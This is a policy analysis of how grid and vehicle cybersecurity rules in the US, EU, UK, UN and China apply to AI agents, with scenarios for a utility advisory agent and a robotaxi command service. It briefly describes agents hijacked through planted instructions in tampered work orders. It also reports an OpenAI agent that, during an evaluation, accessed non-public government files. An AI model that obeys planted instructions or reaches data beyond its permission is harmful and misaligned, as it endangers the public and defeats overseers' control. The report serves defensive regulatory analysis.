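NERC writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) sets out the legal powers behind this. A violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. The standards generally cover equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, which leaves out most local networks and household solar panels.

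Each company rates its control systems as high, medium or low impact, based on how much of the grid they could affect. A computer counts as part of such a system only if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The duties below apply mainly to high- and medium-impact systems.

| Standard | What it requires | What this means for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-004 | Authorise, review and withdraw access | Somebody has to approve access to control systems and protected information, including access through an AI tool |
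| CIP-005 | Guard the edge of the control network | An agent outside has to come in through a controlled entry point |
| CIP-010 | Record each system's software and approve changes | Covers software installed on site, but not necessarily a model on the supplier's servers |
| CIP-011 | Protect information about control systems | Covers the network diagrams and address lists an agent reads |
| CIP-013 | Manage risks from suppliers | Applies when the agent is part of a high- or medium-impact system |
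| CIP-015 | Monitor traffic inside the control network | Could reveal an agent contacting unfamiliar equipment |

The monitoring duty in CIP-015 is new. FERC approved the latest version in August 2026, and companies must comply in phases, according to *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, an article by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities.

The focus on high- and medium-impact systems is becoming a problem. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most of the technology running the grid now lies outside those two categories, and warns that attackers could combine many small compromises into a large one. In March 2026 FERC (2026) approved a stricter standard for low-impact systems, which will require companies to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. The older version applies until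 the new one takes effect.

Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* describes how auditors found affiliates and contractors controlling several companies' generators from one place. Together the generators met the criteria for medium impact, but each company had rated its own systems as low impact. An AI agent in such a control centre could affect far more generation than any one company's rating reflected.

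Almost all the CIP standards predate generative AI and, as Energy Central notes, neither permit nor forbid it. In their October 2026 audit report, FERC's staff found tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot increasingly embedded in the networks the standards cover. Companies generally had the tools under control but handled the tools' access in different ways. The report ties that access to CIP-004 but creates no new standard, as Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* points out.

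Attacks on AI ranked 18th of 21 security risks in a NERC industry survey, according to *CIP Roadmap*, a NERC presentation (Buchanan, 2026), and none of the resulting recommendations is specifically about AI. NERC ran the survey in July 2025 and received only 88 responses, so the ranking is weak evidence of the risk at the end of 2026. Some of the recommendations would still help. For example, NERC wants remote users of low-impact systems to prove their identity with more than a password, which would make it harder to break into the systems around an agent.

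State regulators have questioned utilities more directly. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered 12 electricity, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* explains that the utilities had until 16 November to describe the level of human oversight, their testing and their ability to override each system. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the regulators see a risk in utilities' growing reliance on AI. A member of the commission's staff called the inventory "step zero", which is fair because the order makes utilities disclose what their agents do but doesn't limit it. Arizona opened a similar inquiry in March.

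The CIP standards may also restrict agents by accident. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) describes the standards' limitations when high- or medium-impact systems run in the cloud. Many of the most capable language models run on their suppliers' servers, so these limitations probably discourage utilities from letting such a model command important equipment. NERC is exploring a parallel "100-series" of standards that would better suit cloud services and outside suppliers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). If NERC removes the barrier, it will need to decide what a cloud-hosted agent may control.

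### Electricity in the EU

EU law covers more of a utility's computers. The NIS2 directive applies to whole energy companies, so it covers an AI office assistant as well as a control system. Companies must control access, manage risks from suppliers and report significant incidents, and their senior managers must approve the security measures. For the most important companies, each country must set a maximum fine of at least 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Countries had until October 2024 to turn the directive into national law, and several were late.

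The electricity cybersecurity code, in force since June 2024, adds duties for companies whose failure could disturb power flows between countries. These companies will have to meet either minimum or advanced security controls, depending on how much harm an attack on them could do. The code applies in stages because regulators and grid operators first have to assess the risks and identify the companies.

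Neither law mentions the hijacking of AI agents. The AI Act comes closer by classing an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. The Act's preamble says these components directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the system to function. This description fits a program that warns of overloaded lines better than an agent that runs the grid. However, the Act's main definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so an agent that switches lines could well qualify. An agent that only prepares material for a human decision may be exempt.

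Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to log events, make human oversight possible, and protect the systems against tampered training data and deceptive inputs. These duties would cover several ways to compromise an agent, including planted instructions.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system already on the market by its start date will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early.

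The AI Act's high-risk duties mostly don't apply to cars. Their software is covered by type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before manufacturers can sell it. The Act's high-risk category for road traffic is therefore more relevant to software that manages traffic signals than to a robotaxi's driving system.

### Vehicles

UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life and to monitor for attacks after selling it. Its list of threats includes staff who abuse their access and attacks through the manufacturer's servers. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect software updates from tampering, record which software each vehicle runs and make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle safe. New cars in the EU have had to comply with Regulation 155 since July 2024. Japan also applies both regulations, but the United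 States and China do not.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is a global technical regulation that other countries, such as the United States, can turn into national rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first is numbered 185 in the adopted draft and covers cars, vans, lorries and buses.

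According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer will need a safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety-relevant data. UN News (2026) expected the regulation to enter into force in roughly a month. That is hard to reconcile with the official notice, in which the United Nations (2026) still calls the text a draft and sets out how countries can object. The underlying treaty gives countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the last days of December 2026.

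The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers operators as well as manufacturers. A company has to take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible, a licensed operator has to detect and deal with problems during the journey. Rules on remote commands would fit well in the operator's licence. The main duties depend on detailed regulations, and the government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

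Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, and a driverless car needs no approval before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls, but its cybersecurity advice is voluntary. States add their own conditions. California, for example, has rules on clearing driverless cars from an area and letting emergency crews move them.

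The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule deals with a narrower risk. It bans cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies with close ties to China or Russia from model year 2027, and extends the ban to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. This makes it harder for a hostile government to work through a supplier, but an American company could comply with the rule and still have its agent hijacked. The rule also covers only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not apply to a bus like the Yutong model that Ruter tested in Norway.

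Two mandatory Chinese standards, GB 44495 on vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496 on software updates, resemble the UN regulations. Both have applied to new models since January 2026 and will apply to existing models from January 2028. Chinese authorities also control permission to operate and stopped granting it to robotaxis for several months after the Wuhan stoppage.

### Voluntary standards

Laws often set a goal and leave the method to engineering standards. IEC 62443, a series of standards on securing industrial control systems, divides a network into zones and sets the protection each zone needs. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to find and reduce cyber risks over a vehicle's life, and manufacturers commonly use it to show that they comply with Regulation 155.

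ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. It leaves deliberate attacks to other standards. UL 4600 lists what the safety case for a driverless vehicle should address, but it does not set a minimum level of driving safety.

CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary too.

### Reporting an attack

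| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-008 | An attack that compromises or disrupts a high- or medium-impact grid system | One hour after deciding that it qualifies |
| CIP-008 | An attempt to compromise such a system | The end of the next day |
| EU electricity cybersecurity code | A reportable cyberattack | Four hours |
| NIS2 | A significant incident | A warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours and a final report a month later |
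| AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Serious crashes involving automated driving | Five days |
| UN Regulation 155 | What the manufacturer's monitoring has found | At least once a year |

Reports under CIP-008 go to both E-ISAC and CISA, as GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs* explains.

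Short deadlines do not help until somebody notices the incident. On 18 June 2026, during an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent that no outsider had hijacked accessed non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI says it did not learn of the access until 11 August, so even a one-hour deadline would not have started for almost eight weeks. Ampyx Cyber notes that a utility will usually know less about a supplier's agent than the developer does.

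One part of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires the disruption to be irreversible. Staff can usually reverse a blackout within hours, so a supplier could argue that it does not meet this requirement. A blackout that killed or seriously injured people would still count under another part of the definition.

### A utility agent that only recommends

Suppose a US utility uses an agent to review the next day's outages. The model runs on a supplier's servers, reads protected network diagrams and sends its recommendations to an operator, who decides whether to act on them.

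The agent is probably not a grid control system under the CIP standards. Its advice takes effect the next day and only if a person acts on it, so misusing the agent would not harm the grid within 15 minutes. The utility must still protect the diagrams. According to Texas RE's *Grid Transformation*, CIP-011 and CIP-004 apply to protected grid information in the cloud. The utility must authorise access to the diagrams, check at least every 15 months that people still need it, and remove it promptly when they leave.

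Suppose someone tampers with a work order, as in the earlier example. The agent recommends opening one of the town's two working lines, the operator agrees, and the town loses power. The CIP standards do not require the utility to test the agent against planted instructions or to check that the work order is genuine. They may not require a report under CIP-008 either, because the attacker compromised a program outside the high- and medium-impact systems. A separate federal form, DOE-417, is due within an hour when a cyber event interrupts the grid's operation, so the utility would have to file it once it realised what had happened.

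The agent can also change without triggering a review. CIP-010 requires a utility to record the software on its own high- and medium-impact systems. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that this record stays the same if the supplier replaces the model behind the same product name. The new model could be easier to hijack than the one the utility approved.

If the utility lets the agent open lines without approval, misuse could harm the grid within minutes. The agent would then probably become part of a control system, so many more of the CIP duties would apply if that system were high- or medium-impact. Changing one setting in the approval process could therefore add these duties. The standards would still not require the utility to have a person approve the agent's actions.

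A utility in the EU would have clearer duties. NIS2 covers the agent whether or not it controls equipment, and a hijacking that blacked out a town would very likely count as a significant incident under the directive. From December 2027, the AI Act may also require protection against planted instructions, but only if the agent counts as a safety component, and an agent that reviews maintenance requests may not.

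### A driverless fleet's remote command service

A robotaxi company's remote service can advise a car on a route, tell many cars to pull over, or mark an area as blacked out. Suppose someone hijacks an AI agent with permission to send these messages.

In a country that applies Regulation 155, the manufacturer has to consider attacks through its servers and people who misuse valid access. This covers much of the danger if the manufacturer also runs the fleet. If another company buys and operates the cars, the regulation does not bind that company directly. Regulation 156 probably does not cover a message that marks an area as blacked out, because the message changes how cars behave without installing new software.

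Under US federal law, NHTSA could seek a recall if the cars had a dangerous flaw, and the 2015 Jeep recall shows that poor security can count as such a flaw. The connected-vehicle rule covers software that runs in the vehicle, not on the company's servers. If the hijacked agent stopped the whole fleet in the road and nobody crashed, the crash-reporting order would not require a report. California's two-minute limit for directing a fleet out of an area requires a fast command service and makes protecting that service more important.

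Most of these rules are meant to block commands from people without permission. A hijacked agent sends commands from an approved account with a valid key, so a car would accept them as genuine. No current rule described above clearly requires the car to refuse a genuine but dangerous command. The new UN regulation might, because a manufacturer will have to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. That will depend largely on whether the authorities expect a safety case to cover a hijacked command service.

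### Do these gaps need new rules?

Much of the industry would rather adjust existing rules than add a separate set for AI. NERC's Roadmap, which it drew up with help from industry experts, warns against "layering new compliance requirements indiscriminately". Utilities also have a fair complaint about paperwork. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, one cyber incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. CISA is preparing another reporting rule under a 2022 law. GlobalAutoRegs records that the vehicle manufacturers' association OICA welcomed the UN drafts as a basis for certifying automated driving.

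Standards also take years to write. A NERC vice-president told the American Public Power Association that the operating environment is changing faster than the standards. This supports general rules on access and suppliers over detailed rules about a particular kind of AI, because the detailed rules could be out of date before they took effect. It also means utilities may give agents more authority long before any standard covers it.

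People who argue for more oversight doubt that one-time approval is enough. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the UN rules should be a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". One way to develop them could be to adopt the legal scholar Smith's stricter definition of a safe stop. For grids, Ampyx Cyber proposes that utilities reconsider an AI tool's access or category whenever its permissions, data connections, model or human approval steps change. The firm sells compliance advice and would benefit from more reviews, but its proposal addresses a real weakness.

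The industry has the better argument about incident reports, because a separate form for AI would add work without helping anyone notice a hijacking sooner. Its argument is weaker on changes to an agent's authority. A utility takes on much more risk when it lets an agent make switching decisions without human approval, and a short addition to the CIP standards could require it to test the agent under attack first. In the equivalent test for vehicles, the company's own command service would send dangerous instructions that the cars would have to refuse.
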